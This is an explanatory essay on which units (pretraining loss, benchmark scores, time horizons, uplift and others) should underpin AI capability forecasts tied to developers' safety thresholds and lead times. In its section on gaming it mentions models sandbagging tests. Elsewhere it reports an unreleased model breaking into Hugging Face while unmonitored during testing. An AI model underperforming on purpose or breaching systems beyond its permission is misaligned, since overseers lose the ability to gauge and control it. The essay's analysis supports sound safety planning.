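# Choosing the Units of AI Capability Forecasts for Safety Decisions

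## What a capability forecast is and the units it can use

A capability forecast predicts how able artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be by some date, in a quantity that someone can measure. AI capability has no settled unit like the millimetres used for rainfall or the percentages used for inflation. Forecasters have used a model's error in predicting text, its test scores, the length of job it can finish, and money. The choice matters because companies and governments have begun to attach safety duties to levels of ability. A developer may promise to tighten security or hold back a release once its models can do a certain thing. People preparing for that point need a forecast in a unit that is relevant to the promise, keeps working as models improve, is hard to manipulate and can be measured in time to act.

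Developers began to argue about this in public in late 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies compare their models by how well the models predict text, and published OpenAI's figures as a start. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He released Anthropic's figures too, but argued that the measure has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit on development.

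### The parts of a forecast

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated one ability score for each of 179 AI models from results on 38 tests. They found that the best models had gained about 0.55 points a year, and extended that trend to forecast a score of about 4.4 in October 2028. The unit of this forecast, meaning the quantity it predicts, is the ability score. The instrument is the set of tests and the statistical procedure that turns their results into a score. The probability is expressed as a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67 points for the yearly gain, so three more years would add between 1.35 and 2 points if the trend holds. Ho and colleagues warn that it may not, because extending a straight line doesn't account for what drives the trend. The forecast also doesn't identify anyone who must act when the score reaches 4.4. A forecast for a safety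 decision needs to identify that person and the deadline they face.

A forecaster can also fix the ability and predict the date. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) did this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They also expect a "superhuman AI researcher", probably in 2027, which they define roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their intended readers include AI developers, whom they urge to pause or slow down. This second forecast is hard to check because no test measures what a company would prefer in a hypothetical choice, so two honest people could disagree in 2028 about whether it had come true.

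Even an ordinary test score has more behind it than the name of the test. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public evidence behind AI forecasts and wrote out what a single score depends on. Slightly simplified, the expression is:

score = *h*(ability; protocol, budget, judge) + error

Here *h* stands for one version of one test. The protocol is the prompting and tools the testers supply, the budget is the computing power the model may use to answer, and the judge is the person or program that marks the answers. Changing any of these can change the score even if the model stays the same, so a forecaster who names only the test leaves much of the measurement unspecified.

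### From computing power to effects in the world

Costa describes AI progress as a chain in which resources go into a system, the system behaves in certain ways, and that behaviour interacts with people and institutions to produce outcomes. Forecasters can measure progress at any link.

Inputs are at the near end, chiefly training data and compute, the processing power used to make a model. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observed in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organisation RAND, that officials can see and administer inputs comparatively easily, but that the same input can produce models of different ability. Developers also often do not publish these figures. Costa found no published estimate of training compute for any 2026 model in his sample whose developer keeps its internals private.

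Sarma and colleagues separate three events that forecasters often treat as one. First, an ability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then products and workplaces adopt it. Finally, productivity, employment or national security changes measurably. The gaps between these events vary widely. American factories began to electrify two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right. For safety, the earliest event often matters most, because a dangerous ability can do harm before it is widely used.

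### How developers make and test a model

Developers build a large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots and agents, in stages. They first pretrain the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting it to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from those before it. Pachocki describes the result as a compressor, since anything that predicts text well can also be used to store it in less space. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good attempts. Kaplan says that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and be helpful and honest assistants, among other things.

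*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers. Two systems built on the same pretrained model can therefore differ widely in what they do.

Researchers use benchmarks to measure what a model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking them. Testers must also choose the elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, extra training and computing budget they use to bring out a model's best performance. Weak elicitation can hide progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared several measures of progress and found faster gains on most of them from about the time that reasoning models appeared.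 A coding benchmark called WeirdML V2 showed no such change. Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted the benchmark's conditions, in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

### Six units

**Pretraining loss** measures how badly a model predicts text that its developers kept out of training, so lower is better. For every token, the model assigns a probability to what actually comes next, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69; at one in eight, the loss would be 2.08. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here 2 and 8, which is the number of equally likely options that would leave the model just as uncertain. Loss is close to the input end of the chain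 because it describes the raw model before reinforcement learning. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published loss curves. OpenAI's covers 13 models, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) explains that it uses a fixed set of material from the company's own codebase.

**Benchmark accuracy** is the percentage of questions or tasks that a model gets right. These can be anything testers can grade, from graduate-level science questions to software repairs. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and outside groups run their own tests. Epoch AI tests models under consistent conditions and also collects results from elsewhere, where test conditions often differ between models.

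A model's **time horizon** is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Researchers establish how long people take over each task, have the model attempt the tasks repeatedly, and estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives GPT-4's horizon as 4 minutes, which is the person's working time, not the model's. The tasks are mostly in software. The main publisher of time horizons is METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented its most recent results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

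An **Elo rating**, best known from chess, is a score calculated from the results of head-to-head contests. On the usual scale, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time, and one rated 400 points above about 91%. Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 1,000 to everyone's rating would change nothing. The website Chatbot Arena rates language models using votes from users, who see two answers and pick the better one. Costa interprets these ratings as a measure of how useful people find one model compared with another on whatever questions they bring. A **capability index** is also a relative scale, but it is calculated from results on many benchmarks instead of contests. The best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, is based on a method by Ho and colleagues.

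**Economic value** is measured in money or in paid work. The measure can be a developer's yearly revenue, the market price of the jobs that AI completes, or the share of paid work that AI can do to a customer's satisfaction. Companies disclose revenue, and researchers build tests from work with a known price. Economic value also appears in definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", but Sarma and colleagues point out that this leaves open which tasks qualify and how many make up "most". Revenue is at the far end of the chain, where it depends on customers, prices and competitors as well as on the model.

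**Uplift** is the difference that AI makes to what people or organisations achieve. In the simplest experiment, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI. If the group with AI needs eight hours for a job and the other group needs ten, AI has cut the time by 20%. Economists publish such experiments in ordinary workplaces. Safety testers study uplift in dangerous work, and Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Researchers can also study uplift across a whole company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempts to estimate how much AI speeds up AI development there. Uplift studies are much scarcer than test scores. The 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit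 included 62 benchmark results and four field experiments.

### Logarithmic scales and doubling times

Some of these quantities grow by multiplication. If time horizons run 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes in successive periods, they form a curve that gets steeper on an ordinary chart. On a logarithmic scale, they form a straight line because equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from one minute to two is as long as the step from one hour to two. METR's original study fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against each model's release date. Such a line means that the horizon itself grows exponentially. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) disputes that interpretation.

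The usual summary of exponential growth is the doubling time. If a quantity doubles every *d* months, it grows in a year by a factor of 2 to the power 12/*d*. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* gives two estimates of the doubling time, METR's early figure of seven months and a later one of about 3.5 months. These correspond to yearly growth factors of about 3.3 and between 10 and 11. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor, so a revision that looks modest can change a forecast a lot.

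### How steady progress gives an S-shaped score

Percentages behave differently, because they cannot go below 0 or above 100. Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows a logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α sets how steeply the score climbs. When ability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. Suppose that α is 1 and that ability rises by exactly one point a year:

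| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 1.8% | – |
| 2 | −3 | 4.7% | 2.9 |
| 3 | −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 |
| 4 | −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| 6 | 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 7 | 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 |
| 8 | 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 |
| 9 | 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 |

The pace of progress is constant over these nine years, yet the score seems to stall, surge and stall again. A forecaster in year 4 who had seen the score more than double twice in a row, and expected that to continue, would predict a score above 100% by year 6. Another, in year 8, might conclude that AI had stopped improving. Each added point of ability multiplies the odds (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) by the same factor, about 2.7.

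The value of α reflects how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, α is large and the score rises steeply over a narrow range of ability. At α = 2, the climb from 12% to 88% takes two points instead of four. Real tests also have floors and ceilings. Guessing earns 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, the midpoint of the curve moves from 50% to 60%.

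Two of the other units use the same curve. Elo ratings replace the gap between ability and difficulty with the gap between two players' ratings. For time horizons, METR uses the gap between the logarithm of the model's horizon and the logarithm of the task's length. If each halving of task length moves a model one point along the curve, a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 73% of half-hour tasks, 88% of quarter-hour tasks and 27% of two-hour tasks.

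### Extending a trend or asking forecasters

Two common ways to produce the number in a forecast are extrapolation and human judgement. To extrapolate, as Ho and colleagues did, forecasters fit a line or curve to past readings and extend it. Judgement can be gathered from surveys of specialists or from platforms such as Metaculus, which pool the predictions of many forecasters. People can consider things that a trend line leaves out, such as a coming shortage of chips or a new law. But specialists have no track record on events that have never happened, as Sarma and colleagues note, and the wording of a question can sway them.

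Expert surveys and prediction platforms both require choosing a unit. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines. Prediction platforms need criteria that someone can check, and Sarma and colleagues suspect that this narrows the target and so makes the predicted dates earlier.

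Lifland and colleagues used both methods, comparing several extrapolations with their own overall judgement. The extrapolations all forecast when AI will become a superhuman AI researcher, and they show how much the unit alone can change the date. Extrapolating "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty in the model. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027. An exponential curve fitted to workers' self-reported productivity gains gives mid-2028.

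## Stating the threshold and the time needed to act

Estimates that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive between July 2027 and mid-2028 help only people who have something to finish before then. Anyone commissioning a forecast therefore needs to start with the decision it will inform, including who has to act and at what level of AI ability, called the capability threshold. They also need to know the lead time, which is how long it takes to measure a model, decide what to do and put safeguards in place.

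AI developers have written thresholds into their safety frameworks, the policies that describe which abilities they consider dangerous and how they will respond. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

### How three developers word their thresholds

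Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework to suit more capable models.

For biological weapons, all three companies consider how much a model would help an attacker, which is called uplift. OpenAI's lower threshold, High, applies when a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's threshold covers significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Google DeepMind's applies when a model helps people with low to medium resources in a way that adds to expected harm on a severe scale. The companies measure uplift against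 different baselines. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. For its further threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic uses a world with only the AI models of 2023. The same model could provide more uplift over one baseline than over another, so a forecast of uplift has to include the baseline.

Google DeepMind also states its cyber threshold as uplift, here for high-impact attacks. OpenAI instead describes what the model can do. At the High threshold, the model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. At the upper threshold, Critical, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a high-level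 goal. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks.

For AI research and development (R&D), the companies define their thresholds by comparison with human workers or by the speed of progress. OpenAI's High threshold is an effect equivalent to giving each of its researchers a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Its Critical threshold is either a superhuman research scientist or producing new generations of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at twice its earlier rate for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Google DeepMind has one threshold for automating the work of any Google team that improves AI, and another for progress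 substantially faster than historical rates.

| Implied unit | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift to people | Help for people with basic technical training in making chemical or biological weapons | Help for novices with known biological or chemical threats, and for experts with novel ones | Help for attackers that adds to expected harm on a severe scale |
| Equivalence to a type of worker | A world-leading weapons specialist; the company's whole research staff | A mid-career engineer for every researcher; a superhuman research scientist | Any Google team that improves AI |
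| Acceleration factor | 2 | 5 | "Substantially" faster, with no number |
| Action without human help | – | Exploits for many well-protected systems; the full production cycle of a biological threat | – |

Anthropic defines a doubling in the pace of progress as one year bringing as much progress as two years would have brought before. In its example, compute grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be 81-fold, not 18-fold. The overall pace must also increase. Anthropic clarified in July that it would not count a case in which AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep progress constant. A forecast of how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers would therefore be in a different unit from the company's threshold, although both are multiples.

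None of these thresholds is a test score, so the companies have to use proxies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, describes tests with a score set in advance that may indicate that a threshold has been crossed. Some of these tests can help rule this out, but a high score doesn't establish that it has happened, so OpenAI also consults experts and outside testers. Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests in 2024 because its most accurate ones changed too often. Forecasters therefore can't simply look up the official test for a threshold and predict its score.

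### The European code and the compute filter

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet the safety duties, starting with a framework for managing those risks. The code appears to require that this framework include a capability forecast. METR (2025) published a template for such a framework, drawn primarily from the code's safety chapter, with a section called "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". A tier is a level of risk that a developer defines by what its models can do. OpenAI's framework has three tiers each for cyberattacks, for loss of control, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its descriptions of the tiers contain no dates.

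The European duties apply first to models above a certain amount of training compute. The line stood at 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, when AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) appeared, and it then captured all frontier models. Lawmakers need some way to pick out the models that deserve scrutiny before anyone has tested them, and a developer can calculate compute from the plan for a training run. A common rule of thumb is:

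training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Nobody has to agree on a test or interpret a result, and a small company can tell that it is far below the threshold.

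But compute measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, then after two years a training run of 10^25 operations would produce a model as capable as one that had previously required 9 × 10^25. Models just below a fixed legal threshold would therefore become much more capable. The gains that developers make after initial training further weaken the link between compute and capability. Compute thresholds can be used to select which models must be examined, but they can't replace the examination. OpenAI uses the legal compute thresholds to determine which models its governance framework covers, but doesn't make its Preparedness Framework depend on them.

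### Setting a trigger level

Reaching a threshold is a poor time to start preparing, as OpenAI's experience with its Astra model illustrates. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, which was still in development. It tightened security and paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new controls. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra training and testing jobs were still on hold. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, that the model met the Critical threshold. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported Astra's release two days later.

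OpenAI took 25 days to decide whether Astra had reached the threshold, and was also strengthening its safeguards during that time. In its 2025 framework, the company had not specified safeguards for Critical models but had promised to halt further development until it did. Google DeepMind likewise writes that it may wait until a model reaches a threshold to choose specific safeguards. In such cases, the lead time must include designing the safeguards as well as installing them.

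To leave enough time, a decision-maker can set a trigger level, a lower reading at which preparation begins. Suppose that ability in some unit doubles every *d* months and will reach the threshold *T* on a certain date. One doubling time before that date it is *T*/2, and two doubling times before it is *T*/4. If preparation takes *L* months, it has to begin when ability reaches:

trigger level = *T* / 2^(*L*/*d*)

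The divisor depends heavily on the pace of progress:

| Lead time needed | Divisor if ability doubles every 7 months | Divisor if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10.1 |

The work might take nine months, with one for testing, one for outside review and seven to build and check the safeguards. If the threshold were a time horizon of 40 hours and time horizons doubled every seven months, as METR estimated early on, the trigger for starting work would be about 16 hours. If they doubled every 3.6 months, which is close to METR's later estimates, the trigger would be about 7 hours. A planner who assumed seven months when the true doubling time was 3.6 would start at 16 hours and have only 4.6 months left, about half the time needed.

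Rearranging the same formula gives the time remaining. If today's best model is at level *A*, the threshold is *d* × log₂(*T*/*A*) months away. With a horizon of 10 hours, a threshold of 40 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months, 7.2 months remain. That is too short for nine months of preparation, so the developer must either prepare faster or slow its progress towards the threshold.

Anthropic once used a fixed margin of this kind, a sixfold buffer between its models and a threshold. A quantity that doubles every seven months takes about 18 months to grow sixfold, but one that doubles every 3.6 months takes only about nine. Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. Google DeepMind keeps a buffer without a fixed size. It sets "alert thresholds" designed to flag that a model may reach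 a dangerous level before the next full assessment, and may move them or test more often if progress speeds up.

### When the rule fails

Dividing the threshold makes sense only in a unit where ratios are meaningful. It works for task length in hours but not for Elo ratings, because a rating of 2,000 doesn't represent twice the ability of a rating of 1,000. On a scale like Elo, the planner subtracts the gain expected over the lead time. Ho and colleagues found a gain of about 0.55 points a year in their ability score, so a nine-month lead would put the trigger about 0.4 points below the threshold. For a percentage score, the planner has to use the S-shaped curve. In the earlier example where ability rose by one point a year, a model that scores 88% in year 7 would have scored 78% nine months before. Dividing 88 by 2.4 would instead give about 37%, a score that models passed about two and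 a half years before reaching 88%. If a company has defined its threshold only as "significantly help", the planner has no number to divide or subtract from.

Progress also comes in jumps. If a developer finishes a new model every six months and ability doubles every 3.6 months, each model is about 3.2 times as capable as the last. One model could fall just short of the trigger and the next could land well past it, with only three of the nine months left. Adding the six-month gap to *L* solves this if releases follow the trend, but it raises the divisor from 5.7 to 18. It doesn't protect against a model that jumps ahead of the trend. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High for cyber ability, and then could not rule out Critical for Astra.

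A forecaster outside the company also has to account for unreleased models, because public scores describe only released ones. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Outsiders had no public score for that model from which they could have anticipated the risk. If a company typically uses its models internally for several months before release, an outside forecaster has to add those months to the lead time too.

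### Missed crossings and false alarms

A trigger can fail in two ways. People may go on treating a model as safe after it has passed the threshold, or they may slow down for a model that hasn't reached it. The Hugging Face breach shows what the first mistake can look like. Constantin reported that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The thresholds concern harms that could be far worse. OpenAI tracks risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but only where the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

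The harm from a false alarm is easier to reverse, because a company can restart a paused run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to the breach and the first warning about Astra. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. The alarm about Astra proved correct, but needless delays can harm safety as well as business. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Repeated false alarms could also lead people to ignore the next one.

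Simple arithmetic can help to set the balance. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the extra cost of a missed crossing, and assume that acting in time prevents the harm. If the chance that a model has crossed is *p*, acting is the better choice when:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed crossing would be 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the decision-maker should act at any probability above 5%. OpenAI applies a similarly cautious rule that doesn't use numbers. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

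People will disagree about *M*, but whenever it is much larger than *F*, the forecaster's median date is the wrong one to plan by. Suppose a forecast gives a 5% chance of crossing the threshold by March 2028 and a 50% chance by December 2028. With a nine-month lead time, someone who accepts only a 5% risk of being late would start in June 2027, nine months earlier than someone planning for the median.

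### Four tests for a unit

The decision-maker now has a threshold, a lead time and a tolerance for error, and can judge a proposed unit by four tests.

The unit should rise reliably with the ability that the threshold describes. Such a unit is hard to find for automated AI research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) accept that fast-rising benchmark scores indicate some progress, but they find it unclear how far those scores translate into productivity at work. Most of the benchmarks cover software engineering and leave out tasks such as choosing which ideas to pursue. Chan and colleagues propose that companies also record how researchers divide their time and how much of the R&D budget goes to capital. Measuring acceleration directly, as METR has attempted at Anthropic, comes closer to what the thresholds describe.

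An instrument also has to distinguish between models more capable than today's, at the trigger level, at the threshold and somewhat beyond it. With a divisor of 5.7, the threshold is 5.7 times the trigger level. A set of tasks that is informative only up to twice the trigger level will therefore saturate long before the threshold, meaning that models will score too near the ceiling to tell apart as the decision approaches.

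A good unit is hard to game, meaning that its reading is hard to change without a matching change in ability. A developer may want a high score to attract customers and a low one to avoid a costly safeguard. The model itself may underperform in tests, a behaviour known as sandbagging. OpenAI plans to respond to sandbagging by drawing out the model's full ability by other means or assuming a cautious upper bound. Outside testers can also help, but *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluator in OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.5. Its central proposal is that independent bodies, rather than companies with a commercial interest in continuing, should decide whether a model has crossed the red line.

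Finally, the unit must be measurable early enough to act on. Developers can measure pretraining loss, the basis of OpenAI's proposed limits, during training. OpenAI's fivefold acceleration criterion is much slower because the speed-up has to last for several months, and the company calls it a lagging indicator. If "several" means three, AI would advance as much as it would in 15 months at the 2024 pace before anyone could confirm that the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic reduces this delay by counting an expected doubling as well as an observed one, so its threshold depends partly on its own forecast.

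## Forecasting pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is available earlier than any other measure of a new model's ability. Developers can measure it during training and often predict it before training begins. It is harder to connect to the safety thresholds, because none of the three developers defines a dangerous ability by how well a model predicts text.

### Calculating loss and perplexity

For a text of *N* tokens, the formulas are:

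loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

perplexity = *e*^loss

Here *p*₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token, *p*₂ to the second, and so on. Researchers also call the loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token and a model gives the four words probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.04. The negative logarithms are 1.61, 2.30, 0.69 and 3.22. The loss is their average, 1.96, and the perplexity is about 7.1. "Chocolate" adds the most to the loss because the model gave it the lowest probability.

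Differences between good models look tiny on this scale, but they add up over a long text. If one model's loss is 0.03 lower than another's, it gives a 1,000-token passage about 10 trillion (*e*^30) times as much probability.

### Scaling laws

Loss falls in a regular way as developers enlarge a model, train it on more text or use more compute. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. A simple version for compute is:

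loss = *E* + *A* / *C*^*b*

*C* is the training compute. *E* is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute because text is never fully predictable. Researchers estimate *E*, *A* and *b* from small training runs. In the invented example below, the floor is 0.50, and each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss above the floor by a fifth.

| Training compute (operations) | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
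|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 10^21 | 0.80 | 1.30 |
| 10^22 | 0.64 | 1.14 |
| 10^25 (predicted) | 0.33 | 0.83 |

The three small runs together use about 0.1% of the compute of the large one. A developer can therefore predict the large run's result with little compute, then check the prediction as training proceeds. According to the online chapter *Scaling Laws*, leading developers rely on such fits when they commit a year of a computing cluster's time. Loss suits prediction because it averages over a very large number of tokens, so chance variation on any one token hardly affects it. Small improvements also always change the loss, whereas they may not change whether an exam answer is marked right or wrong.

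A scaling law predicts the loss that a given training method will reach with a given amount of compute. It doesn't predict when someone will find a better method, and a better method would change *A* and *b*. A forecast of the loss that developers will reach by 2028 is therefore much less certain than a forecast for a run that starts next week. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute, which would help outsiders separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods.

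Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and often far less, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The laws in California and New York use 10^26 operations as their threshold for a frontier model. Kaplan argues that algorithms have improved so quickly that loss now reflects a model's ability much better than training compute does. Unlike the compute thresholds in current law, a limit on loss would at least reflect improvements in algorithms.

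### From loss to performance on tasks

Researchers have argued for years about whether smooth progress in loss can produce sudden new abilities. In 2022, a group from Google, Stanford and elsewhere collected tasks on which small models scored near chance and larger ones did well. The group called these emergent abilities and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extending the small models' results. Three Stanford researchers replied in 2023 that much of the suddenness came from the marking. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long, the model has the same chance of getting each token right, and the marker accepts only a perfect answer:

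| Chance of each token being right | Loss on the answer | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 59.9% |

The model improves steadily from one row to the next, but its share of perfect answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. When the Stanford group gave partial credit, many of the jumps became gradual.

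All-or-nothing scoring can still matter most for safety, since a cyberattack with one wrong step may fail completely. A forecaster who accepts the Stanford argument should still expect successful attacks to rise quickly at some point, but can use the argument to find a smoother measure to extrapolate.

Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict from loss, because loss depends only on the probability of the right answer. Suppose a model assigns 30% probability to the right option and no more than 25% to any wrong one, so it answers correctly. A later version assigns 40% to the right option but 45% to a wrong one, so it answers incorrectly, although its loss on the right answer has fallen from 1.20 to 0.92. To predict the score, a forecaster also has to predict how the model will spread the remaining probability over the wrong options.

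Using small training runs to forecast the benchmark scores of larger models has had mixed success. In one test on eight benchmarks, researchers predicted the scores of models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They came within 2 percentage points on four benchmarks, but their average error on the other four was 6.9 points. Scores on those four also varied more between neighbouring checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. These results are for models that have only been through pretraining. Reinforcement learning then adds abilities that a loss forecast doesn't cover.

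### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. According to 凤凰网's summary of his reasons, loss captures a wide range of abilities in a single number and saturates less easily than ordinary benchmarks. Developers can use it as a warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. They can also measure it before reinforcement learning, a stage that may carry risks of its own.

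OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761 in November 2026, and an unreleased model reached 0.732. Pachocki links a loss of about 0.76 to groundbreaking results in mathematics and expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. These are observations about OpenAI's past models and a guess about its next ones, and no formula connects a loss of 0.70 to a particular ability.

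Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times. A forecaster who extended the old line in February would have expected a fall of less than 0.02 by November, while the new line gives 0.12. The difference of 0.10 equals more than four years of progress at the old pace.

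The choice of line matters just as much for the next forecast. At the new pace, OpenAI would go from the unreleased model's 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four, by the end of March 2027. At the old pace, reaching those values would take about 17 and 28 months.

### Explanations for the acceleration

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had a backlog of improvements. It had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The break in METR's fit falls at about that time. OpenAI could then have made several larger runs in quick succession with compute it already had. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly right, but treats it as the explanation that others have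 to beat.

If gw is right, the pace should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. It may not slow if AI systems are now helping to discover better training methods. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027, and Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki expects AI to contribute. A few months of fast progress fit both explanations. OpenAI's pretraining losses over the next year should help to distinguish between them, particularly if OpenAI also publishes the compute used for each run.

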